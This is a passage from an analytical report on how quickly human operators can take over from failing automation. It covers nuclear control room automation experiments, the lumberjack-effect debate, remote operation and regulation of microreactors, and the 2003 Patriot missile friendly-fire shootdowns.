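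### What time out of range says about takeover time

Time out of range depends on takeover time, how fast the plant drifts, and how well the operator corrects it. Suppose a failing pump takes 20 seconds to push a concentration outside its limits. If the operator raises the flow after 15 seconds, the concentration may never go out of range. If the operator acts after 30 seconds and needs another 10 to restore the concentration, it is out of range for 20 seconds. If the operator never notices, it is out of range for 40 seconds of the first minute.

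With these invented figures, the average of 16.7 seconds under full automation could mean that nearly everyone acted late, or that people caught six faults in ten before they had any effect and missed the other four. A designer would need to know which, because a faster way to switch to manual might help in the first case but would not help someone who had not noticed the fault.

The alarm may explain part of the result. It lit up only after a quantity had left its limits, so anyone who waited for it responded too late to keep that quantity in range. People running the plant by hand had to follow the trends and could see a tank drifting before the alarm. An earlier alarm might therefore have helped people more under full automation than under manual control. Under full automation, the operator also had to switch the pump to manual before adjusting it, although that takes only a moment.

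Shutdowns probably distort the measure in the other direction, because a reset returned the plant to a neutral state and cut short the time out of range in the worst failures. Shutdowns after faults were most common with adaptable and full automation, so the measured times may understate how poorly those levels performed.

The computer recorded the state of the plant about once every five seconds. This interval has little effect on an average over more than a hundred faults, but it is long enough for a driver to complete a takeover. The records included every pump and valve setting, so the researchers could have estimated the time of each operator's first action to within about five seconds. Oxstrand and colleagues, working on the same project, included "time to initiate" among their recommended measures of task performance, but Le Blanc and colleagues do not report it.

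### How far to trust the differences

Le Blanc and colleagues report means without significance tests, and the participants varied widely, averaging from 2 to 35 seconds out of range in the minute after a fault. Each score is capped at 60 seconds, so one person in 16 can change the gap between two levels by at most 3.75 seconds. The gap between manual and automatic control was 10.9 seconds, so at least three people must have contributed to it. The gap of 1.2 seconds between manual and intermediate control could come from a single participant who did 19 seconds worse at the intermediate level. The experiment therefore supports the overall pattern but does not show that people recover better under manual control than at the intermediate level.

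The report is also unclear about how many faults each average is based on, giving both 8 and 16 per person at each level. The 16 is probably an error, since two faults in each of four runs make 8, which also fits the total of 32 faults per person over the whole study.

Practice mattered almost as much as automation. Average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, and participants were still improving when the study ended. Le Blanc and colleagues do not report this improvement by level of automation, so it is unclear whether more practice would narrow the gap between manual and automatic control. Licensed operators have far more training than the participants, but the participants met 32 faults in just over five hours of running and knew that more would come, whereas a real operator might wait years for one.

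### Did people lose track of the plant?

To test whether a loss of situation awareness explained the slow recovery, the researchers froze the screen three times in each run and asked which quantities were out of range and what had happened in the past three minutes.

On the question about the plant's present state, people scored 6.83 out of 7 under manual control and about 6.95 at the other levels. This question was easier with automation because the plant was usually in order and "nothing" was the right answer. On the question about recent events, they scored 5.81 out of 6 under manual control, 5.74 at the two middle levels and 5.73 under full automation. Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that automation had reduced awareness, based only on the 0.08-point difference between manual control and full automation on the second question. Nearly everyone scored close to full marks, so the questions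 were probably too easy to reveal a loss of awareness. The experiment therefore does not establish why recovery was worse under automation.

Participants' opinions of the automation levels did not match how well they recovered. They rated adaptable automation as the most stable and least complex level and said it left them the most spare attention, but they recovered better at the intermediate level. They also reported no significant difference in their own performance between levels.

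Oxstrand and colleagues used the experiments to revise a framework for control room designers. The first version treated the amount of automation, the kind of mental work it replaces and the operator's freedom to change it as separate design choices. The researchers could not separate the effects of these choices in a working simulation, so they combined them into one. In the framework, they also warn that operators are less likely to notice a failure when the automation seldom fails, so designers who make automation more reliable must also make its failures easier to see.

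### The lumberjack dispute

Linda Onnasch and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in 2014, in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The more work the automation does, the better performance is while it functions and the worse people do when it fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The 18 experiments used very different tasks and seldom reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by how much was automated and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from 1 (same order) to −1 (opposite order). The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed.

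The effect was much stronger in experiments comparing automation that only gathers and interprets information with automation that also helps to choose an action. It averaged −0.90 after a failure, although only two of the six experiments seem to have measured it. At Idaho's intermediate level, the software proposed remedies, so it was helping to choose an action, yet people recovered almost as well as under manual control. The large drop came at the levels where the software could act without approval. This fits Onnasch and colleagues' advice to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery matters.

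Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that any of this applied to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments had used participants other than students, and those four showed no consistent effect. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people did the main task after the automation failed, and it found no difference between levels of automation. The meta-analysis therefore contained almost no evidence about how professionals recover from failed automation, for or against the lumberjack effect.

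Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned the idea of levels of automation. They cited a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had given up rigid definitions of the levels. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that do not form a single scale. The Idaho researchers had similar difficulty separating the parts of their framework.

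The two men then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full nuclear plant simulator, with a computerised procedure system that did varying amounts of the work. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures or change their workload, and it improved their situation awareness.

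Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The automation never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that did not close, and the procedure system kept working and could help the crew deal with it.
- The awareness test asked which plant readings were important, which a well-trained operator may know without knowing what the readings currently are.
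- The crews' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.
- There was no measure of routine performance, so the experiment could not show a trade-off.

The most important of these for takeover time is that the automation kept working, so the experiment does not show how quickly the crews would have taken control from a failed system. Idaho's faults were closer to a takeover, because the participant had to override the software or make up for a pump it could not manage. The lack of a measure of routine performance matters less here, since a designer can study how people recover without studying how they perform the rest of the time.

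Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered two of these points in slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, which appear to describe the same experiment. They argued that the method was sensitive enough because studies using similar methods in the same laboratory had detected the expected effects. They also said that scores on the awareness test had varied between scenarios. Neither argument addresses the objection that the procedure system never failed. In their formal reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), they accused their critics of misrepresenting the study, responded to all five criticisms and kept their conclusion.

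The slides also describe a study that comes closer to a real takeover. In 2009, at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, automation brought a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators watched and stepped in when systems failed. The operators were not used to automation that ran the whole plant. The researchers searched the performance data for signs that operators had fallen out of the loop, identified 17 probable cases, and had a process expert examine them. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

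This study is the best evidence against applying Idaho's result directly to licensed crews, but it was exploratory and seems to have used only a high level of automation, so it cannot show whether the same crews would have recovered faster with less automation. In a 2002 experiment at a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people handled failures. Most participants were engineers, who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system.

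Professional crews may recover better because they know the plant, follow practised procedures and can check each other's work. The Idaho participants had none of these advantages. But no experiment in the dispute gave licensed crews different levels of automation, made the automation itself fail and timed their first control input. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the effect in real workplaces is still an open question. In a 2021 talk at NASA, Wickens argued that designers can reduce the harm without automating less, by making it easier to see what the automation is doing.

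### The planned study with real operators

Le Blanc and colleagues wanted to answer the question in Idaho's Human Systems Simulation Laboratory, a full-scale control room that researchers can reconfigure for different plants. They proposed to recruit working operators, for example from Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor, and compare manual control, full automation and several versions of a computerised support system. The plan covered a new large reactor and a small modular one, and included a second round of experiments after the designers revised the support system. The team would have turned the results into design requirements for highly automated plants.

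By 2017, the laboratory was working with NuScale Power, a company that planned to run 12 small reactors from one control room. Their paper, *A Human Automation Interaction Concept for a Small Modular Reactor Control Room* (2017), presents a design concept and an experimental test of it. The abstract gives no results and still describes the trade-off between automation and human performance as unsolved. It is unclear whether working operators ever took part in the comparison proposed in 2015.

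The 2015 work produced a preliminary framework but not yet the planned tool to help designers apply it. Ten years later, researchers were still building facilities to study the question. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) attributes the renewed interest to economics, as developers of advanced reactors nearing deployment are considering automating more of the operators' work.

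## Microreactors designed to run with few or no operators on site

A microreactor is a nuclear reactor small enough to build in a factory and deliver by lorry. Most designs produce no more than a few tens of megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 in a large plant. Developers hope to sell them to mines, Arctic towns and military bases that now depend on diesel. *Digital Twin Framework for the Resilient Remote Monitoring and Operation of Nuclear Microreactors* describes the cost of traditional on-site operation as an obstacle and proposes running the reactors from a central location.

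Staffing one control room post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each, before counting leave and training. A 1,000-megawatt plant can spread those wages over more than 600 times as much electricity as a 1.5-megawatt one.

Developers therefore want software to run the reactor while a person watches from a distant control room, perhaps supervising several reactors at once. This could lengthen takeover time, because the operator gets little practice, relies on sensor data alone, and may have to divide attention between reactors. In drone studies reviewed by Nuclear Engineering International, performance fell and workload rose as operators supervised more aircraft.

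### Sandia's review of the human role

Sandia National Laboratories, a Department of Energy laboratory, examined these plans for the NRC. In *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (2020), Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat reviewed research and regulations and interviewed five experts from the NRC, the Electric Power Research Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory. They did not measure takeover times and had no working microreactor to study.

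The experts expected operators mainly to monitor the reactor and occasionally adjust its power. Fleming and colleagues repeated Endsley's warning that more reliable automation makes the out-of-the-loop problem worse. The closest comparisons they found for remote monitoring were in wind, solar and other power plants. At Enel Green Power in Chile, for example, 17 operators supervised 36 plants from a control centre. Communication failures were one of their main problems, so the company added different kinds of backup channel.

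A wind turbine that loses contact can stop, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and an operator who has lost the link cannot tell whether the cooling is working. Fleming and colleagues also asked designers to consider how accurately remote sensors show the reactor's state, because the operator has no other way to check it.

They paid much less attention to skill loss. Notes from the interview with NRC staff include a brief warning that limited operating experience may degrade performance. Elsewhere, Fleming and colleagues suggested that remote operators might need to know less than today's operators because they would handle the controls less often. But the team also expected emergencies to include unfamiliar situations that operators would have to reason through. These two expectations are hard to reconcile if, as Bainbridge warned, automation leaves people the hardest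 tasks. The team recommended simulator training, which could help, but did not estimate how much an operator would need.

They also found that the NRC's methods for reviewing control rooms concentrated on manual actions and might miss errors made by someone supervising software remotely. They recommended adding System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards before a design is complete. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, maps who or what controls each part of the system, asks when each command would be unsafe, and then works out how someone might come to give an unsafe command. For example, a command to raise power might be safe when the operator sees current readings but dangerous when the link has frozen and the readings are ten minutes old.

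### Making the time budget longer

Designers can also make a slow takeover acceptable by making accidents develop more slowly. A small core helps because it can regulate itself. An expert from Los Alamos explained to Fleming and colleagues that when the generator draws more heat, the core cools and contracts slightly, fewer neutrons escape, and the chain reaction speeds up. When the core gets hotter, the opposite happens. In a test for Kilopower, a project to develop small reactors for space, engineers turned off all active cooling without shutting the reactor down, and its temperature still fell.

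In most designs, removing the heat that radioactive material in the fuel produces as it decays after shutdown is harder than stopping the chain reaction. A reactor that has run for a long time produces roughly 6.5% of its full power just after shutdown, 1.5% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. An hour after shutdown, a 3,000-megawatt core still produces about 45 megawatts, but a 5-megawatt core produces only 75 kilowatts. The smaller core may be able to lose that much heat to the surrounding air without pumps.

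If *E* is the heat that the core and its surroundings can absorb before damage begins, then

time budget = *E* / (heat produced − heat lost)

Suppose *E* is 4,000 megajoules. If the core produces 1,000 kilowatts more than it loses, the budget is 67 minutes. If the surplus is 50 kilowatts, the budget is 22 hours. If losses catch up with production before the core reaches its limit, the budget never runs out. (These figures are invented, and the formula treats the surplus as constant. Decay heat falls with time, so the real budget would be longer if the cooling held steady.)

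Fleming and colleagues sorted reactors by how soon someone must act to keep passive cooling working or replace it. They took their approximate times from industry guidance written after the Fukushima accident.

| When people must act | Who could do the work | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Generally never | Nobody needed | No limit |
| Long term | People bringing equipment from elsewhere | 24 hours or more |
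| Medium term | People using equipment stored on site | A few hours after extra staff arrive, or about 8 hours in all |
| Short term | Trained people already at the controls | Soon after the event |

A reactor with nobody on site has to fit one of the first two rows, unless an operator can do the necessary work over the link. Designers of small modular reactors, which are larger than microreactors, have claimed that their reactors can go this long without operator action. Babcock & Wilcox designed its mPower reactor to remain safe for at least 72 hours after an accident without operator action. That is more than 200 times the 20 minutes that the draft standard tested at Oak Ridge allowed for diagnosing the most severe accidents.

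Removing on-site staff saves money but lengthens the response to a fault. If a repair crew needs three hours to learn of a fault and 30 hours to reach an Arctic site in bad weather, a 24-hour time budget is too short. Fleming and colleagues noted that help might take considerably longer than a day to reach remote sites. Designers should compare the time budget with the time needed to notice the fault plus the slowest plausible journey.

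Passive cooling can also fail. Many systems rely on natural circulation, in which hot fluid rises and cooler fluid sinks without a pump. The pressures driving this flow are small, so a modest loss of cooling can disrupt it. Fleming and colleagues gave the example of an earthquake that knocks cooling fins off a heat exchanger. Such a system may be very reliable against faults inside the plant but much less predictable when something outside damages it.

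Engineers can test parts of a microreactor's cooling design without a nuclear reaction. Idaho National Laboratory built a full-scale copy of the cooling loop for MARVEL, a test reactor of about 20 kilowatts of electricity, and used it to confirm that natural circulation could remove the heat. According to R&D World's *DOE clears key safety step for MARVEL* (2026), those results contributed to the safety analysis that the Department of Energy approved for the reactor's first chain reaction. The results support the cooling design under normal conditions, but a larger reactor or a damaged loop needs its own tests.

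The experts disagreed about whether microreactors would need a prompt human response in an emergency. NRC staff said the answer depended partly on how the reactor was kept safe. They were less worried about a reactor that shuts itself down through physical effects than about one that relies on complex software to move active components, because they would need confidence that the software could work without a person ready to step in.

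### Work that physics cannot remove

Even if the core can cool itself indefinitely, an attack can require a response much sooner. The interviewees mentioned hacking, sabotage by insiders, theft of nuclear material, and explosives that could spread it. A hacker could also falsify the sensor readings to keep a remote operator from noticing anything wrong. Guards, locks, and separate communication channels may matter more against these threats than a faster control room response.

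The expert from Los Alamos imagined a broken reactor waiting seven days before its return to the factory. The same expert thought that soldiers losing control of a military base might have to shut the reactor down and remove it. They might not have seven days to wait. Passive cooling would protect the core during that time, but the reactor would still be within the enemy's reach.

A safe shutdown can leave a base without electricity. The time available to restore power then depends on how long the batteries and diesel generators last, and the time needed depends on whether someone can repair or restart the reactor. People also have to load fuel, maintain equipment and decide how to handle damage the designers did not foresee. They have more time for these jobs than operators have to respond to an emergency cooling failure in a large reactor, but someone with the right skills still has to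 be available in time.

### Project Pele and the first test reactors

In Project Pele, the Defense Department, now renamed the Department of War, is developing a transportable reactor to power military operations, and Idaho National Laboratory will host its tests. BWXT, a Virginia company, is building it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the gas-cooled reactor will produce 1.5 megawatts of electricity.

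Project Pele's schedule has slipped. In 2024, the Department of Energy's *Department of Defense Breaks Ground on Project Pele Microreactor* gave 2026 as the earliest date for operation. Power Magazine later reported that BWXT was still assembling the modules in Lynchburg. The company planned to ship the system to Idaho in four containers in 2026, and formal testing was to start in 2027 at the earliest. Developers now expect the reactor to produce electricity in 2028.

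In December 2025, Idaho National Laboratory's *INL advances Department of War's Project Pele demonstration microreactor* announced the first delivery of fuel, which Nuclear News' *Project Pele progress* (2025) described as a full core. The fuel consists of uranium particles the size of poppy seeds, with coatings that withstand great heat. The core can therefore get hotter before the fuel releases radioactive material, which should help to lengthen the time budget. However, Pele has not yet provided any evidence about how well people can supervise it or take over.

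Other companies have started smaller tests. On 4 June 2026, Antares Nuclear achieved a controlled chain reaction in its Mark-0 reactor in Idaho. According to Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*, the reactor used the same type of fuel as Project Pele's, and Antares is sharing its data with that project. Pace (2026) reported in *Behind America's microreactor revolution* that a third new US reactor had reached the same stage by early July.

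Mark-0 produced no electricity, but Antares plans to supply electricity to military bases by September 2028. The Mark-0 test could confirm that the core behaved as the physicists predicted, but not whether a remote operator would notice a fault after months of uneventful operation.

The Energy Department authorises test reactors like Mark-0 through its own safety process, while commercial reactors need an NRC licence. In Utah Public Radio's *This Idaho nuclear reactor could one day power deep space missions* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists accused the department of stripping down safety and security oversight in its accelerated reviews. Antares replied that it was meeting all safety requirements.

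In August 2026, the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate microreactors at military installations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The contracts therefore make the companies, rather than soldiers, responsible for running the reactors. Neither the Army nor the Energy Department appears to have published a minimum crew size or a remote-operation rule specific to microreactors.

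### What the NRC allows and what it has proposed

The NRC's older rules, from 1983, set a minimum number of licensed operators for each plant. Developers who wanted fewer had to justify an exception. NuScale planned six licensed operators for its 12-reactor plant and had to show in exercises that a reduced crew could run it.

In March 2026, the NRC completed an alternative called Part 53. The NRC's draft staffing guidance, *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, lets the applicant propose the number of operators and their qualifications. The NRC then judges whether the proposal suits the design and the workload.

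Part 53 also creates a category for plants whose safety analysis does not rely on human action in an accident. These "self-reliant-mitigation facilities" use generally licensed operators instead of individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Another law firm, Pillsbury, compares the new licence to an airline pilot's qualification for a type of aircraft, because an operator who qualifies on one reactor design can run any plant of that design.

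Even at these plants, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (July 2026 version) allow only licensed operators to use the controls, with limited exceptions, and require each plant to maintain its approved staffing level. A licensed operator must supervise fuel loading in person, unless the plant refuels while running. Before a plant departs from its licence conditions in an emergency, a suitably licensed operator must approve the departure.

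Part 53 allows software more control over routine power changes. A reactor may adjust its output to electricity demand without an operator ready to refuse unsafe requests, provided an automatic system can block them. This does not by itself authorise anyone to leave a reactor unattended.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further in May 2026, when it proposed *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*, known as Part 57. According to the NRC's summary, applicants could include systems for off-site or autonomous operation and adjust staffing to match the smaller human role. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule.

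To qualify under the proposal, a developer would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly three years of natural background exposure in the United States. The reactor could contain at most ten tonnes of nuclear fuel material. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that developers could show they meet the dose limit by analysing a worst-case accident. If the dose stayed below the limit even if nobody intervened, takeover time would not affect whether the reactor met the limit, though it would still matter for security and for restoring power.

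The HMHI Lab's *Human Systems Engineering for Remote Operations of Automated Nuclear Microreactors* describes Westinghouse's eVinci as a design for remote sites with minimal on-site staff. The lab is studying displays that would help off-site operators manage unfamiliar situations. This research is necessary because the proposed rules would allow remote operation before anyone has much experience with it.

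In October 2026, the NRC also completed a rule that lets developers use data from Energy Department and military demonstrations in commercial applications. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, critics feared that the rule would weaken independent review, while the NRC said it would still judge each application itself. Applicants have to explain how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration, and for a remotely operated plant, one difference may be where the operators sit. A test with engineers beside the reactor can show how slowly the core heats up when cooling fails. To find out whether a remote operator would respond in time, the developer would have to run the reactor from a distance, introduce faults without warning and measure how long the operator takes.

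## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery, which the US Army uses against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles, may have a minute to respond, whereas microreactor designers hope to give operators hours or days. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A failed takeover only partly explains the loss of the Tornado and hardly explains that of the F/A-18, although writers on automation often cite it for both. Freedburg (2017), for instance, attributed deaths involving Patriot missiles, Tesla cars and Airbus jets to operators who could not switch quickly enough from monitoring a computer to directing it.

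### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station with two operators. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". Software classifies the track as an aircraft or a type of missile based on its flight profile, point of origin and whether it follows the rules for friendly traffic. The software also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen.

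In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at anything the software has classified as a threat unless an operator watching the system stops it. Engineers call this arrangement a human on the loop. In both modes, an operator can abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the same decade. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a missed warhead would be far worse than a mistaken shot. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its software handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

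Upgrades from 1988 allowed Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to manage every step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. After the war, the Army was confident in the system despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and it reduced the training and experience of its crews.

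Confidence in the Patriot rested partly on doubtful figures. According to official statistics cited in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), it destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its success rate below 9%.

### The loss of the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found about the loss of the second aircraft.

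A Patriot crew in the area was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Without a data link, the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, but it could still check for Mode 4, the encrypted form.

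The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning, and the pilot and navigator did not know about it. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF signal during the mission.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for one heading straight at them. They got no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) check and launched. The Patriot hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

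The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Bode and Watts write that the Army used Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes how the crew had to "decide whether to engage" and then launched the missile. This suggests that the operators authorised the shot rather than failed to stop it. If so, they already had control when they made the mistake, and a faster takeover would not have helped.

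### One minute or less than ten seconds

The British board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds. A 2026 policy paper from ARI, a Washington advocacy group, however, puts the time from detecting the Tornado to hitting it at less than ten seconds. The figure is part of the paper's argument for a legal minimum decision time before a lethal engagement.

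ARI cites Hawley's *Patriot Wars* for this, but the report gives no decision time for either shootdown. The closest it comes is a remark by Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre and described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The board's figure of one minute is much better supported than the figure of ten seconds, which is also hard to reconcile with the distance. The Times reported that the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit. To cover that distance in ten seconds, the missile would have had to leave the launcher at the moment of detection and average 5,760 mph.

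ARI may have confused the Patriot with the Tor-M1, which Iran used to shoot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Bode and Watts, whom ARI also cites, report a reaction time of about ten seconds for the Tor-M1. They also write, citing CBS News, that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to veto a shot in automatic mode. They are describing the system in general, and in the same chapter they quote the board's figure of one minute for the Tornado.

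The crew had a time budget of one minute. The summary does not report how much of that minute the crew used, so it does not give a takeover time. The deadline was probably based on the missile the crew thought it was facing. The Times equated 16 miles with one minute of flying time, which implies a speed of 960 mph, too fast for an aircraft descending to land. Since the Tornado was not attacking the battery, the crew could safely have waited much longer, but nothing on the screen showed this.

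### The standby remedy and the loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a person to double-check before any launch. Ballistic missiles left so little time that they did not want to give up automatic mode, so they kept the batteries in it but put the launchers on standby. The software could still classify a threat and select it for attack, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

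| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready only prepares it to fire, but in automatic mode, with a hostile track on the screen, it amounts to an order to fire. The remedy added a human step, but it also meant that a harmless-sounding command could launch a missile.

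On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.

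The tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that the interceptor uses its own seeker on the final approach. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker locked on to the F/A-18. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought the aircraft down and that White died instantly.

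Hawley thought the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Psychologists call this a mode error, an action that would be right if the machine were in a different mode. Takeover time cannot measure an error like this, because the first control input set off the launch.

The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley called this conclusion hindsight. Before the missile arrived, the director would have had to realise that a preparatory order had started an attack, then work out that the target was false. Hawley doubted that even the launch crew knew it had fired on an F/A-18.

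A separate command to fire, or a warning that a ready launcher would fire at once, might have prevented the accident. The Air Force instead stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can land before that approval arrives, so Hawley thought the decision had taken Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The restriction was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

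### Hawley's work for the Army

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot a substantial success. The board counted nine Iraqi missiles apparently shot down, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, of which 18% were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three in 12, apparently because it adds an incident on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar without hurting anyone.

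Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, says that the 18% rate led Vane, the commander of the air defence centre, to ask the Army Research Laboratory to study how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about using the automatic mode. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley himself claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error automation will cause, but not how many or when.

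He replied to Vane that nobody can watch closely for hours while nothing happens, so the Army should not build a system that depends on it. He also warned of the out-of-the-loop problem that Bainbridge and Endsley had described in other settings. Bode and Watts report that the laboratory identified poor vigilance as a key factor in the shootdowns. The British account of the Tornado shootdown does little to support this, since the Patriot crew saw the track, checked IFF and fired within a minute. Vigilance may matter more in other incidents than in this one.

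Hawley's criticism of the training fits the accidents better. Crews qualified by carrying out set drills correctly, so they had little practice with cases the drills did not cover. Like the software, they were reliable in expected situations and poor in unusual ones. Hawley concluded that a system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

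According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the laboratory's team mainly recommended that the Army redesign Patriot's automation to give operators effective control and that it reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley described the Army's progress on these recommendations by 2017.

| What Hawley called for | What the Army had done by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Treat the system as fallible | Accepted this, and taught trainees to question its classifications |
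| Give people more control over firing | Added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch |
| Train crews on difficult cases | Added situations like those of 2003 to existing courses, but did not adopt the new training methods |
| Train for longer | Changed little |
| Keep crews in the job until they are expert | Continued to move people on too soon |

Software tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley does not give incident rates or decision times from before and after the changes, so it is hard to tell how much they helped. His report is largely a personal account by someone whose warnings the Army had ignored. But the British board independently criticised the training, and the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control.

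Hawley traced some of the trouble to the way the Pentagon buys equipment, which fixes the requirements at the start and postpones most user testing until the design is nearly finished, when changes are expensive. *Machine Failing* treats this as the main cause of the shootdowns. The strongest evidence is that many of the faults were old. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also found before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it.

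A known fault had already kept a Patriot battery from stopping a Scud in 1991. The Scud killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The fault was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

### Automation bias in the control station

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Bode and Watts consider it a major cause of the Patriot shootdowns. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several shootdowns in detail. They argue that automation has reduced operators to a role that is small but almost impossible to perform. In their view, human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, know what is happening around them, and can question its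 output.

The Army encouraged automation bias. According to the British board, it trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It is less clear that the bias caused either shot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked IFF and got no reply, which agreed with the symbol on the screen. But the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the check gave the crew almost no new information. A more sceptical crew would have needed other evidence, most of which was at battalion headquarters, and the radio connection to headquarters was poor.

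The F/A-18 shootdown fits the idea even less well. ARI presents it as a case of a person approving a machine's decision, but the tactical director did not mean to approve an attack. The director may have believed the missile was real and still wanted to wait before firing. A general lesson about doubting the computer would not have corrected the director's false belief about what the order would do.

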